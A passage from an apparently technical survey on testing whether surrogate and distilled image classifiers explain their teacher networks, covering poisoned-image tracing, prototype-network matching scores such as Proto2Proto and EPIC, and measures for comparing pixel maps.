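| Trace | 99.99 | 100.00 | 0.643 | 0.569 | +0.09 |
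| Trace, compressed gradients | 99.99 | 99.97 | 0.565 | 0.418 | +1.3 |
| Pseudo, compressed gradients | 99.99 | 100.00 | 0.554 | 0.665 | −1.3 |
| Conjugate | 1.65 | 50.61 | 0.552 | 0.454 | −81.25 |
| Embedding | 99.71 | 100.00 | 0.430 | 0.261 | −13.98 |
| Trace without the denominator | 99.99 | 99.97 | 0.344 | 0.125 | +0.13 |

The pseudo and conjugate kernels agree with the network almost equally well on clean images, with tau values of 0.554 and 0.552. But the pseudo kernel traces poisoned images with a precision of 99.99%, compared with 1.65% for the conjugate kernel. Their agreement with the network on clean images does not reveal this difference.

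The published precision of 1.65% and recall of 50.61% for the conjugate kernel can't both be right. The clean and poisoned test sets are the same size, so a method that finds 50.61% of the poisoned images must have a precision of at least 34%, even if it also flags every clean image. The figures may be in the wrong columns, but the kernel would still fail the test, because it would have found only 1.65% of the poisoned images and about half of its flags would have been false alarms.

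Tau on poisoned images would not have revealed the problem either, since the conjugate kernel scores higher on it (0.454) than three kernels that trace well. But the conjugate surrogate is 81 points less accurate than the network on images with a yellow square, which shows that it mostly fails to reproduce the network's response to the square. This is a reason to measure output agreement on the inputs that the explanation is about.

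Good tracing is weak evidence that a surrogate explains the network in other ways. The trace kernel without its denominator has the lowest tau in the table but traces as well as the best. The test also uses only the kernel's similarities, not the surrogate's weights $W$. And a yellow square is conspicuous, so a kernel that detects it could find other images with squares even if it resembles the teacher in nothing else.

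### When the top five examples are a small part of the score

Engel and colleagues also looked at how the contributions $A(x,x_i)^c$ are distributed over the training set. In every case they examined, the score came from many images, and no small group dominated. They conclude that showing only the top images can mislead.

Suppose 5,000 photographs of dogs each contribute 0.002 to the score for "dog", and another five contribute 0.05 each. Each of the five contributes 25 times as much as any of the others, but together they supply only 0.25 of the total score of 10.25, or about 2%. Showing only these five would suggest that the model recognised the dog by comparing it with a few particular photographs, when it would be more accurate to say that it relied on what thousands of dog photographs have in common. Two models could also have the same top five photographs and still differ in almost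 everything that determines their scores.

The spread of contributions may come from the surrogate rather than the network. Engel and colleagues attribute it to the denominator in their kernel, since contributions were much less spread out without it. Park and colleagues, by contrast, cite earlier work with datamodels in which a prediction often depended on only a few training examples. That finding also partly reflects the method, because datamodels use a penalty that pushes small scores to zero. Researchers should therefore report what share of the total contribution the displayed examples account for, and check whether it changes with the kernel or the penalty.

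### Finding mislabelled images

Another way to judge example-based explanations is whether they help people repair a dataset. Akbarnejad and colleagues took the cars and horses from CIFAR-10, mislabeled 45% of the training images, and trained a network on them. Its accuracy was 64.8%. They then repeatedly picked a test image the network had misclassified and found the closest training image not yet shown. A user would check that image's label and correct it if necessary.

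A network retrained on the corrected labels reached nearly 90% accuracy after the user had seen about 4,000 images chosen with GPEX, compared with about 7,000 chosen with representer points. Akbarnejad and colleagues observe that some training images have such large representer weights that they appear among the top examples for almost any test image. When they ignored the weights, this happened less often, but the weighted sum then no longer reproduced the network's score.

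Finding wrong labels faster helps anyone cleaning a dataset, but it is only indirect evidence that GPEX identifies the training examples the teacher relies on. GPEX learns its kernel with a separate network while the teacher stays fixed, and the only link between them is that GPEX's outputs have to match the teacher's. A mislabelled car can be close to a misclassified car in the separate network's representation simply because they look alike. A kernel from an unrelated image network might find the wrong labels just as quickly, but the experiment does not test this. A more direct test would remove the images that GPEX selects for a prediction, retrain the teacher and check whether the prediction changes more than it does after removing random images of the same class.

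### Tests based on the class of the example

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, proposed three minimum requirements for any method that explains a prediction by a similar training example:

- **Model randomisation test.** The method ranks the training examples using the trained network and again using an untrained one. The rank correlation between the two lists should be close to zero.
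- **Identical class test.** The top training example should belong to the class that the network predicted. With $C$ equally common classes, random scores would pass $1/C$ of the time, as *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) notes.
- **Identical subclass test.** Hanawa and colleagues randomly merge the original classes into two large ones and train a network to tell these apart. For a cat that the network classifies correctly, the top example should be another cat, not a frog that happens to be in the same large class.

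These are some of their average results:

| Method | Randomisation | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of loss gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Cosine similarity of last hidden layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine similarity of all hidden layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Cosine similarity of raw inputs | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Influence functions | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |

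Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine similarity of gradients, which does best on both class tests. They present only the randomisation test as a check of faithfulness. The class tests assess plausibility, since users will distrust a model that seems to label something a cat because it resembles a dog.

Engel and colleagues object to evaluating a kernel by the class of the example, because the aim is to reflect the network's behaviour. The results in the table support them, since comparing raw inputs beats influence functions on both class tests without involving the network. A method could pass the identical class test every time by picking a random training image from the predicted class. If a surrogate and teacher both label a CIFAR-10 photograph "horse", each could pass with any of the 5,000 horse images in the training set, even if they have no examples in common.

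## Do surrogate and teacher rely on the same image parts?

Two models can recognise a bird by its likeness to the same training photograph but rely on different parts of the bird, such as the head in one model and the wing in the other. Prototype networks record which parts they match, so a researcher can compare a teacher and student of this kind part by part.

### How a prototype network classifies

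The bird classifier of Chen and colleagues represents a photograph of 224×224 pixels as a 7×7 grid, in which each cell holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. Each of the network's 2,000 prototypes is a vector of the same length. The classifier measures the distance from each prototype to every cell and scores only the closest match.

In the weighted vote that decides the species, each prototype starts training with a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. If the network had only the two head prototypes from the earlier sparrow example, its score for "clay-coloured sparrow" would be 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23, and its score for "Brewer's sparrow" would be 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53. Chen and colleagues readjust the weights at the end of training.

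These distances are informative because training arranges the vectors to make them so. Besides rewarding correct labels, the training objective pulls at least one cell of each image towards a prototype of the right species and pushes every cell away from the prototypes of other species. The training data label the species but not parts such as heads or wings, so two networks trained separately can come to rely on different parts.

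### Training a student to share the teacher's prototypes

In *Proto2Proto*, Keswani, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) try to pass the prototypes of a teacher prototype network on to a smaller student prototype network. They add two losses to the student's usual training objective.

The global explanation loss is the average distance between the teacher's prototypes $p_i^T$ and the student's prototypes $p_i^S$:

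$$L_{\text{global}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert p_i^T-p_i^S\rVert$$

The patch-prototype correspondence loss compares the two models' grids, but only at the teacher's active patches. An active patch is a cell that is the closest match to at least one prototype and lies within a distance $\tau$ of it. If $\omega^T(x)$ and $\omega^S(x)$ are the two grids of vectors for image $x$, and the mask $M^T(x)$ is 1 at the teacher's active patches and 0 elsewhere, the loss over $N$ images is

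$$L_{\text{ppc}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\lVert M^T(x_n)\cdot\big(\omega^T(x_n)-\omega^S(x_n)\big)\big\rVert$$

A cell that no prototype selects has no vote, so the student is free to represent it differently.

The *Supplementary Material for Proto2Proto* (2022) gives both losses a weight of 10 and sets $\tau$ to 100 during training. This threshold probably excludes nothing, because features in the network of Chen and colleagues lie between 0 and 1, so two vectors of 256 numbers can be at most 16 apart. In the final version of the method, the student also uses the teacher's final layer unchanged.

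### Counting active patches and measuring their overlap

Keswani and colleagues propose three measures of how close the student comes to the teacher. If $A(x)$ is the set of a model's active patches in image $x$, the average number of active patches is

$$\text{AAP}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}|A(x_n)|$$

A student should have about the same number as its teacher. The average Jaccard similarity compares where the patches are:

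$$\text{AJS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{|A^T(x_n)\cap A^S(x_n)|}{|A^T(x_n)\cup A^S(x_n)|}$$

Suppose each model has three prototypes, and we number the grid cells from 1 to 49. For one photograph, the closest cells and their distances are:

| Prototype | Teacher's closest cell | Student's closest cell |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 10 (distance 0.2) | 10 (distance 0.3) |
| Wing | 24 (distance 0.5) | 25 (distance 0.4) |
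| Tail | 40 (distance 1.5) | 40 (distance 0.8) |

Without a threshold, the teacher and student each have three active patches. They share cells 10 and 40 out of four distinct cells, so the overlap is 0.5. With a threshold of 1, the teacher loses cell 40, leaving it with two active patches to the student's three, and the overlap falls to 0.25. With a threshold of 0.45, the teacher keeps only cell 10 and the student keeps cells 10 and 25, so the overlap is 0.5 again. Lowering the threshold can only remove active patches, but it can raise or lower the overlap.

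The same threshold can also affect each model differently. An ordinary student learns its own features, so a distance of 1 between them may not mean the same as it does in the teacher. A Proto2Proto student doesn't have this problem because it copies the teacher's features. Keswani and colleagues chose the test threshold by searching over 0.1, 0.45, 1, 5 and infinity. They report that their student stayed closer to the teacher than an ordinary student did at every threshold, though the size of the gap varied.

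Neither measure accounts for which prototype selected a cell. If the teacher's head prototype and the student's tail prototype both select cell 10, the cell counts as shared.

### Matching the prototypes themselves

The prototype matching score compares individual prototypes. For each one, Keswani and colleagues list the closest cell in every test image. Two prototypes are similar if their lists often contain the same cell for the same image. An ordinary student's prototypes come in no particular order, so the method first has to decide which of them corresponds to which of the teacher's. It uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. If $\pi$ is a pairing and $Q_j$ is the list for prototype $j$, the score is

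$$\text{PMS}=\frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\text{MJS}\big(Q_j^T,\,Q_{\pi(j)}^S\big)$$

Suppose the teacher's head prototype has a similarity of 0.9 to the student's prototype 1 and 0.8 to prototype 2, while the teacher's wing prototype has similarities of 0.7 and 0.1. Pairing the head with its best match leaves prototype 2 for the wing, for an average similarity of 0.5. The Hungarian algorithm pairs the head with prototype 2 and the wing with prototype 1, for an average of 0.75.

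MJS is a modified Jaccard similarity. For two lists $A$ and $B$, with $m'$ the length of the longer one, it is the average over $\alpha=0.1, 0.2, \dots, 1$ of

$$\frac{\min(|A\cap B|,\ \alpha m')}{\min(|A\cup B|,\ \alpha m')}$$

Keswani and colleagues introduced the modified Jaccard overlap because the ordinary version seemed too low for long lists. In their example, two prototypes select the same cell in 1,000 of about 10,000 test images, so the ordinary overlap is 1,000/19,000, or 0.05. A low score is reasonable here because the prototypes disagree on 90% of the images. The score would also be just as low for 100 images with ten matches. The modified version gives 0.29. When two prototypes agree on half the images, the modified version gives 0.82 and the ordinary one gives 0.33.

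A matching score is therefore much higher than the share of images on which the prototypes agree. If all pairs of prototypes did equally well and every list had one cell per image, scores of 0.16 and 0.79 would mean agreement on about 5% and about 46% of images, respectively.

### Results on birds and cars

In the main experiments, the teacher is a ResNet50 and the students are smaller ResNets. The ordinary students are prototype networks that learn without the teacher. These are the results for birds:

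| Model | Active patches | Overlap | Matching | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 teacher | 20.24 | 1 | 1 | 79.22 |
| ResNet34, ordinary | 18.17 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 78.31 |
| ResNet34, Proto2Proto | 19.33 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 79.89 |
| ResNet18, ordinary | 39.77 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 75.47 |
| ResNet18, Proto2Proto | 19.23 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 79.80 |

The ordinary ResNet34 comes within a point of the teacher's accuracy and has nearly as many active patches, but its patches are mostly in different places and its prototypes hardly correspond to the teacher's. Accuracy and patch count are therefore not enough to show that a surrogate works like its teacher. The Proto2Proto student's patches overlap much more with the teacher's, and its prototypes match the teacher's much more closely.

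On photographs of cars, Keswani and colleagues also tried two established ways of distilling a network's internal features. Hint training makes the student copy a whole feature map, and relational distillation makes it reproduce how the teacher's representations of different images relate to each other.

| ResNet18 student | Active patches | Overlap | Matching | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
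| Ordinary | 32.67 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 79.96 |
| Hint training | 28.13 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 81.52 |
| Relational distillation | 30.85 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 83.31 |
| Proto2Proto | 29.61 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 84.00 |

The teacher has 29.22 active patches and an accuracy of 85.31%. Relational distillation is within 0.7 points of Proto2Proto in accuracy but far behind it in matching. By the conversion above, its prototypes select the same cell as the teacher's on about 9% of images, compared with 38% for Proto2Proto.

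Keswani and colleagues also tested the losses separately with the ResNet18 student on birds. The global explanation loss, which acts directly on the prototypes, raised the matching score only from 0.18 to 0.31 when used alone. The correspondence loss, which acts on the grid, raised it to 0.61, and both together gave 0.69. The global explanation loss probably helped less because a prototype has meaning only in relation to the features it is compared with. If the student's grid represents a head by different numbers from the teacher's, copying the teacher's head prototype gives the student a vector that may match something else. Adding the teacher's final layer to the student raised the score to 0.74. Even without the usual training objective, a student with both losses and the teacher's final layer reached 79.44% accuracy.

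The results do not include how often the student and teacher give the same label. The agreement rates for distilled networks showed that two models with accuracies of 79% and 80% can still disagree on many images. On those images, both models may rely on the same patch for different reasons.

### How much overlap would chance produce?

When two models each have about 20 active patches in a small grid, many will coincide by chance, so an overlap of 0.30 does not mean that the ordinary ResNet34 shares almost a third of its teacher's explanation. Keswani and colleagues give no chance level, so the figures below are new estimates based on their average patch counts. The estimates assume a 7×7 grid because their study follows the settings of Chen and colleagues.

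If the teacher has $a$ active patches and the student has $b$, and both sets fall at random among 49 cells, they share $ab/49$ cells on average. The expected overlap is roughly

$$\frac{ab/49}{a+b-ab/49}$$

For the ordinary ResNet34, $a=20.24$ and $b=18.17$. The models would share 7.5 cells out of 30.9 distinct ones, an overlap of 0.24.

| Student | Reported overlap | Overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|
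| Birds, ResNet34, ordinary | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Birds, ResNet34, Proto2Proto | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Birds, ResNet18, ordinary | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Birds, ResNet18, Proto2Proto | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Cars, ResNet18, ordinary | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Cars, ResNet18, relational distillation | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Cars, ResNet18, Proto2Proto | 0.62 | 0.43 |

The ordinary ResNet34's 0.30 is therefore only slightly better than random placement. The ordinary ResNet18 scores higher, at 0.42, because it has twice as many active patches, which also raises its chance level. On cars, the ordinary student does no better than chance. The Proto2Proto students remain well above chance, although by much less on cars (0.62 against 0.43) than on birds.

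Random placement also sets the chance level too low, because some cells are more likely to be active than others. Chen and colleagues crop each photograph to the bird, so the corners contain mostly background. If both models placed their patches at random but only within the same 40 cells, the expected overlap for the ordinary ResNet34 would be 0.31, slightly above the reported 0.30. The reported overlap is therefore no evidence that the two models rely on the same parts. A better chance level would be the overlap between the teacher's patches in one photograph and the student's patches in another, which preserves each model's tendency to place patches in certain positions. It would also avoid the error introduced above by using average counts, since the number of active patches varies between images.

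### Does the training make the scores meaningless?

Proto2Proto trains the student on quantities closely related to those that the measures assess. If the student had the same prototypes as the teacher and the same features at every cell, both models would select the same cells and all the scores would be perfect. High scores might therefore show only that the student minimised its losses. The same problem arises when students train on their teachers' pixel maps.

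In the method's favour, the scores come from test images, so the correspondence the student has learned extends beyond its training data. The method also aimed to make the student use the teacher's prototypes, and the scores are fair evidence that it does. They are weaker evidence that the two models would respond alike if the image changed. A student could copy the teacher's features on ordinary photographs but diverge from it when a branch hides the bird's head. Covering the matched part and comparing the drop in both models' scores would test this. Neither loss directly trains the student to respond as the teacher does to such changes.

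Another limitation, which Keswani and colleagues acknowledge, is that teacher and student must have the same number of prototypes, because the global explanation loss compares them one by one. This excludes surrogates that are easier to understand because they have fewer prototypes. They reply that prototypes add few parameters and that existing methods can merge similar ones after training. When they reduced the car student from 2,000 prototypes to 960, its matching score hardly changed (0.70, down from 0.72), but its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 74.0% and its overlap from 0.62 to 0.33. Part of the fall in overlap was unavoidable, because the smaller student had only 13.69 active patches. Even if all of them had been among the teacher's 29.22, the overlap would have been about 0.47.

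### A cell can depend on pixels outside it

Each cell of the grid corresponds to a square of 32×32 pixels, but its vector can depend on much of the photograph, because the convolutional layers combine information from neighbouring areas many times before they produce the grid. A match at a cell may therefore reflect content outside its square, and two models can select the same cell and still rely on different pixels.

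In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured how much a prototype's match depends on pixels outside the box shown to users. For each test photograph of a bird, they took the prototype with the strongest match and drew the box around the top tenth of the similarity values. They then searched for small changes to the pixels outside the box that would weaken the match as much as possible. If the match depended only on the box, these changes would have no effect. For the network of Chen and colleagues, with a ResNet34 as its base, the changes reduced similarity to the prototype by 23.7% on average, lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 68.2%, and often moved the box.

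The size of the problem depends on the network's design. For TesNet, a prototype network that compares vectors by projection instead of distance, similarity fell by only 3.4%. A teacher of the other design and a TesNet student could have the same active patches even though the teacher's matches depended far more on the background.

These are worst-case changes, which ordinary photographs are unlikely to contain. Sacha and colleagues also show that training can reduce the dependence. They covered random rectangles in the training images and added a loss that penalises the network if its similarity map changes when everything outside the box is hidden. Together these cut the fall in similarity from 23.7% to 1.7% without lowering accuracy on unaltered images. Anyone who plans to compare a student's patches with a teacher's could train both this way. Retraining a teacher that is already in use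 would change the model that needs explaining, so the researcher would have to measure the misalignment and report it with the overlap.

Even the pixels inside the box may match for a reason people cannot see. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, added noise too faint to notice to selected regions of bird photographs. In one case, a network had matched a head prototype to the bird's head, but after the change it matched the prototype even more strongly to the bird's stomach. The networks still classified all the altered photographs correctly, so checking the predicted labels would not have revealed the change.

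Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment is closer to what happens in practice. They compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen if the images came from different sources. The networks then matched compressed test photographs of these species strongly to sensible-looking parts. The similarity scores dropped sharply for the uncompressed versions, which look almost the same to people. The networks had learned to use traces of the compression, but the explanation showed only one bird's head next to another.

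A student could select exactly the same heads as a teacher trained on such data, but because of their plumage. Its overlap with the teacher would be perfect, yet people would not learn from it that the teacher relies on compression. Comparing both models on compressed and uncompressed versions of the same photographs would reveal the difference. Hoffmann and colleagues present their results as a call for caution, not a rejection of prototype networks. They found that training on altered images makes the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate.

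### Consistency and stability describe one model

Most evaluations of prototype networks involve only one model. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, introduced two scores that depend on human labels for 15 bird parts, such as the back, breast and eye. They draw a 72×72-pixel box around a prototype's best match and record which labelled parts are inside it.

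The consistency score is the share of prototypes that keep to one part. If $a_{ij}$ is the share of test images of prototype $j$'s species in which part $i$ is inside the box, the score for $M$ prototypes is

$$S_{\text{con}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\Big\{\max_i a_{ij}\ge 0.8\Big\}$$

If a prototype's box contains the eye in 27 of 30 photographs, the prototype is consistent, because its highest share is 0.9. If the box instead contains a wing in 12 photographs, the belly in 10 and a leg in 8, the highest share is 0.4 and the prototype is not consistent.

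The stability score is the share of cases in which the box contains the same labelled parts after the researchers add random noise to the photograph. If $o_j(x)$ is the set of parts in prototype $j$'s box, $\xi$ is the noise and $I_j$ is the set of test images of that prototype's species, it is

$$S_{\text{sta}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{x\in I_j}\mathbb{1}\{o_j(x)=o_j(x+\xi)\}$$

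Across five base networks, Chen and colleagues' classifier scored 15.1% to 31.6% for consistency and 53.8% to 60.4% for stability. Most of its prototypes therefore do not represent a single bird part, and calling one a "head prototype" because it came from a picture of a head can be misleading. Huang and colleagues' improved network scored 56.5% to 72.0% for consistency.

They treat inconsistency as a defect, which it is in a model that people will use directly. But a surrogate may need the same inconsistency to represent its teacher accurately. If the teacher's prototype matches the wing in one photograph and the belly in the next, a surrogate that always matches the wing is easier to understand but misrepresents the teacher. With a ResNet34 as the base, 15.1% of the original classifier's prototypes were consistent, compared with 70.6% of the improved one's. Both have ten prototypes per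 species. If a researcher used the improved network as a surrogate for the original, any one-to-one pairing would match a consistent prototype with an inconsistent one in more than half of the pairs.

Equal consistency scores would not show agreement either, since one model might always use heads and the other tails. A researcher could still use the part labels to compare the two models by pairing their prototypes and checking how often both boxes contain the same labelled part. This would distinguish a student that selects a neighbouring cell on the same wing as the teacher from one that selects the feet.

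### Giving an ordinary network prototypes

Proto2Proto needs a teacher that already has prototypes, and most networks have none. Researchers have found two ways to add them.

A surrogate can keep the original network's feature layers and replace its final classifier with a prototype-based one, as *ProtoQuant* (2026) does. The new classifier may label images differently from the old one, so their agreement needs checking. If the feature layers are also retrained, the prototypes may no longer describe the original network. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) argues that when feature layers and prototypes are trained together, it is impossible to separate the quality of the prototypes from the changes in the features.

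*DisParQ* (2026) measured how large these changes can be. Fine-tuning the feature layers raised the accuracy of a simple classifier on ProtoQuant's features from 85.2% to 89.1%, but lowered the average overlap between ProtoQuant's parts and parts outlined by people from 33.7% to 9.3%. The parts found after fine-tuning were clearly different from those in the original features.

The alternative is to rewrite the final layer so that the outputs cannot change. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) splits the weight vector for each class into several prototype vectors that add up to the original. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025), in *EPIC*, instead recombine the network's feature channels, the separate numbers in each cell's vector. If $v$ is the average of the cell vectors and $A$ holds the final layer's weights, the class scores are $Av$. EPIC multiplies the features by an invertible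 matrix $U$ and the weights by its inverse:

$$Av=(AU^{-1})(Uv)$$

The two changes cancel out, so the network with EPIC always gives the same output as the original. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 is 80.8% accurate with or without EPIC, while InfoDisent, an earlier method that trains a new classifier on the same network, reaches 67.8%. Each new channel acts as a prototype, and EPIC illustrates it with the five training images that activate it most.

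Borycki and colleagues choose $U$ to make the channels pure, meaning that where one channel is strongest, the others are close to zero. For a cell vector $p$, the purity of channel $k$ is $p_k/\lVert p\rVert$. Suppose an image has a single cell with vector (3, 4), and the weights for "horse" are (1, 1). The score is 7, with 3 from the first channel and 4 from the second, and their purities are 0.6 and 0.8. A rotation turns the vector into (5, 0) and the weights into (1.4, −0.2). The score is still 7, but it now comes entirely from the first channel, which has a purity of 1.

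The original explanation uses two prototypes and the new one uses only one, although the network has not changed. Both describe exactly how the final layer adds up its evidence, as would countless other choices of $U$. EPIC selects one because it is easier to interpret. A weight vector can also be split into prototypes in different ways. For example, (2, 2) is the sum of (2, 0) and (0, 2), but also of (1, 2) and (1, 0). If a researcher applied EPIC separately to a teacher and a student, a low matching score could therefore come from different choices of $U$ instead of different evidence. Using the teacher's $U$ for both would help only if the student's channels already had the same meaning as the teacher's.

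People could not easily predict the network's decisions from EPIC's explanations, even though its prototypes are linked exactly to the network's scores. Borycki and colleagues showed people an image with explanations for the network's two highest-scoring classes and asked which class the network had chosen. Participants were right 56.8% of the time on ImageNet and 55% on birds, compared with 50% for guessing. EPIC also works only for networks that average their feature grid and then apply a single linear layer, which excludes many designs.

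## Do their pixel maps agree?

Most image classifiers have no prototypes to compare, but researchers can compare the teacher's and surrogate's pixel maps of the same photograph cell by cell. The result depends on the choice of score and on several decisions made before scoring.

### Decisions before the score

A pixel map usually explains one class. If the teacher answers "horse" and the student answers "dog", maps of each model's own answer explain different classes. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues avoid this by explaining the teacher's predicted class in both models. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, explain the true class instead. One of their teachers is right on 76% of test images, so for the other 24% the map explains an answer the teacher did not give. The teacher's predicted class is the better choice for explaining the teacher's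 decisions.

Some maps do not involve a class. *XD-RCDepth*, which estimates distances, explains the average predicted distance. Two models could agree on which pixels affect this average but differ on which ones affect the predicted distance of a particular car. *HumP-KD* (2026), on recognising fire in photographs, averages a layer's feature maps and sets negative values to zero. The map for "fire" is therefore identical to the map for "no fire". If two such maps agree, both networks have strong activations in the same places, but the networks may use those activations differently.

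The choice of explainer can change whether distillation appears to improve a student's pixel maps. *Transferring Visual Explanations* distilled a ResNet-34 student under five settings and compared each result with an undistilled student. Under Grad-CAM, two settings raised the localisation score by 4–6%. Under Guided Grad-CAM, every setting lowered it by about 8% or more. Comparing the student's maps with the teacher's would have the same problem.

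Both maps should also come from comparable layers, since early layers mostly respond to edges and textures and late layers to whole objects. *HumP-KD* shows maps from three separate teacher layers next to a student map made by multiplying three stages together. Multiplying almost erases any cell that is close to zero at one stage, which does not happen in the teacher's maps.

Maps of different sizes need resizing, and shrinking them can hide a disagreement. Suppose the teacher's map is (0.8, 0, 0.2, 0) and the student's is (0, 0.8, 0, 0.2). They have no highlighted cell in common, so their cosine similarity is 0. If we average each pair of neighbouring cells, both maps become (0.4, 0.1) and the cosine is 1. Enlarging the smaller map avoids this loss but adds no information. A 7×7 map enlarged to 224×224 pixels still contains only 49 separate measurements, so a significance test that treated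 all 50,176 pixels as independent would greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

Negative values in a map mark evidence against a class. If the teacher's map is (3, −2) and the student's is (3, 2), the second region counts against the class in the teacher but supports it in the student. The cosine similarity of the maps is 0.38 with the signs kept, 0.83 if we set negative values to zero as Grad-CAM does, and 1 if we take absolute values. Keeping the signs is best when the explainer provides them.

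Normalisation can change the score too. Dividing a map by its total does not affect the cosine, but min-max scaling does, because it subtracts the lowest value and stretches the result to run from 0 to 1. The maps (0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24) and (0.24, 0.25, 0.25, 0.26) are both almost flat, and their cosine is above 0.99. Min-max scaling turns them into (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5, 1), and the cosine falls to 0.33, even though the original differences were tiny and may be noise.

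### Six measures on four cells

Even when all these decisions are fixed, common measures can disagree about which of two students is closer to the teacher. Suppose a photograph has four regions in a row, and the maps are:

- **Teacher:** (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0)
- **Map A:** (0.7, 0, 0.1, 0.2)
- **Map B:** (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1)

Map A exactly matches the teacher's value for the most important region but swaps the second and fourth. Map B ranks all four regions in the teacher's order but spreads the importance more evenly.

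Two of the measures below are new here. Structural similarity compares the averages of two maps and how their values vary together. Leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero, it is

$$\frac{2\bar a\,\bar b}{\bar a^2+\bar b^2}\cdot\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(a,b)}{\mathrm{var}(a)+\mathrm{var}(b)}$$

Software normally computes this in small windows and averages the results, but four cells are few enough to treat as one window. The earth mover's distance treats importance as piles of earth and finds the least work needed to turn one map into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. To turn the teacher's map into map A, we move 0.2 by two cells, which takes 0.4 units of work. For map B, we move 0.1 from the first cell to each of the other three, which takes 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6 units.

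| Measure | Map A | Map B | Closer to the teacher | Claim it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.93 | 0.89 | A | The models rely on their main regions to a similar degree |
| Pearson correlation | 0.86 | 0.91 | B | Regions above average in one map are above average in the other |
| Rank correlation | 0.20 | 1.00 | B | The models order the regions alike |
| Top-two overlap (Jaccard) | 0.33 | 1.00 | B | A user who sees only the top regions would see the same ones |
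| Structural similarity | 0.86 | 0.65 | A | The maps look alike |
| Earth mover's distance (lower is closer) | 0.4 | 0.6 | A | The models look in roughly the same place |

Cosine similarity ranks map A higher because of one region. The products of the teacher's values and map A's add up to 0.50, and the first region accounts for 0.49 of that, so the swap of the other two regions hardly affects the score. Subtracting each map's average first, as Pearson correlation does, is enough to reverse the ranking.

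If the values are accurate, covering a region would lower a model's score by the amount on its map. Covering the first region would lower the scores of the teacher and student A by 0.7, but student B's by only 0.4. Covering the second would lower the teacher's score by 0.2 and student B's by 0.3, but would not affect student A's. Student A therefore shows more accurately how much the teacher depends on its main evidence, while student B is more accurate about which evidence comes second.

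As with training examples, rank correlation gives unimportant cells too much weight, and Grad-CAM maps often contain many ties at zero. Top-*k* overlap again depends on *k*. Both maps score 1 when only the top region is counted, but map A scores 0.5 when the top three are counted.

The earth mover's distance is the only one of the six that accounts for the distance between cells. If the teacher's map has all its importance in the first cell, the distance is 1 for a student that highlights only the second cell and 3 for one that highlights only the fourth. Cosine similarity is 0 for both. Accounting for distance helps when the maps are slightly misaligned, but neighbouring cells can contain different things, such as a bird's foot and the branch under it. The basic version also requires both maps to have no negative values and the same total.

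A researcher should therefore choose a measure that fits the claim before seeing the results. Using both cosine similarity and rank correlation is a reasonable default, since a student can score well on one and badly on the other, as in the example.

### Does ordinary distillation bring the maps closer?

Ojha and colleagues tested whether students become more like their teachers in ways they weren't trained to. They used three kinds of distillation. The first trains the student to match the teacher's output probabilities, and the second trains it to copy the features of a middle layer. The third, a contrastive method, moves the student's late features for an image closer to the teacher's features for the same image and away from the teacher's features for other images.

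For 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the researchers computed Grad-CAM maps for a teacher, a distilled student and an independent student of the same design. They then counted how often the teacher's map had a higher cosine similarity to the distilled student's map than to the independent student's. If distillation had no effect on the maps, this would happen about half the time. To check this, they compared two independent students with different random starts, and the result was close to 50%.

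Matching probabilities and the contrastive method both raised the share clearly above 50% in a pair of ResNets and a pair of VGG networks (an older design). Copying a middle layer raised it less. Ordinary distillation therefore moves the student's maps towards the teacher's, even though the student is never trained on them.

The share does not measure how close the maps become. If distillation raised the cosine from 0.80 to 0.81 on every photograph, the share would be 100%. If it raised the cosine from 0.3 to 0.9 on 60% of photographs and lowered it slightly on the rest, the share would be 60%. Telling these cases apart would require the average cosine for each student.

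Ojha and colleagues explain the result with linear classifiers. If a linear student matches a linear teacher's scores on one more independent input than there are features, it must have the teacher's weights. The argument requires data that vary in every direction. In the earlier two-pixel example, the pixels are always equal, so no number of images can determine the weights. Distillation can transfer the teacher's reliance on a feature only if that feature varies separately from the others in the images.

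They also compared behaviour, which does not require an explainer. They altered photographs slightly until the ResNet-50 teacher changed its answer, then showed those images to the students. The images fooled the independent student 44% of the time and the distilled students 48–52% of the time. In the VGG pair, the rate rose from 62% to 70% for students that matched probabilities and to 80% for those that copied a middle layer. Copying a middle layer moved the maps least but transferred this weakness most, so map similarity and shared behaviour can rank distillation methods differently.

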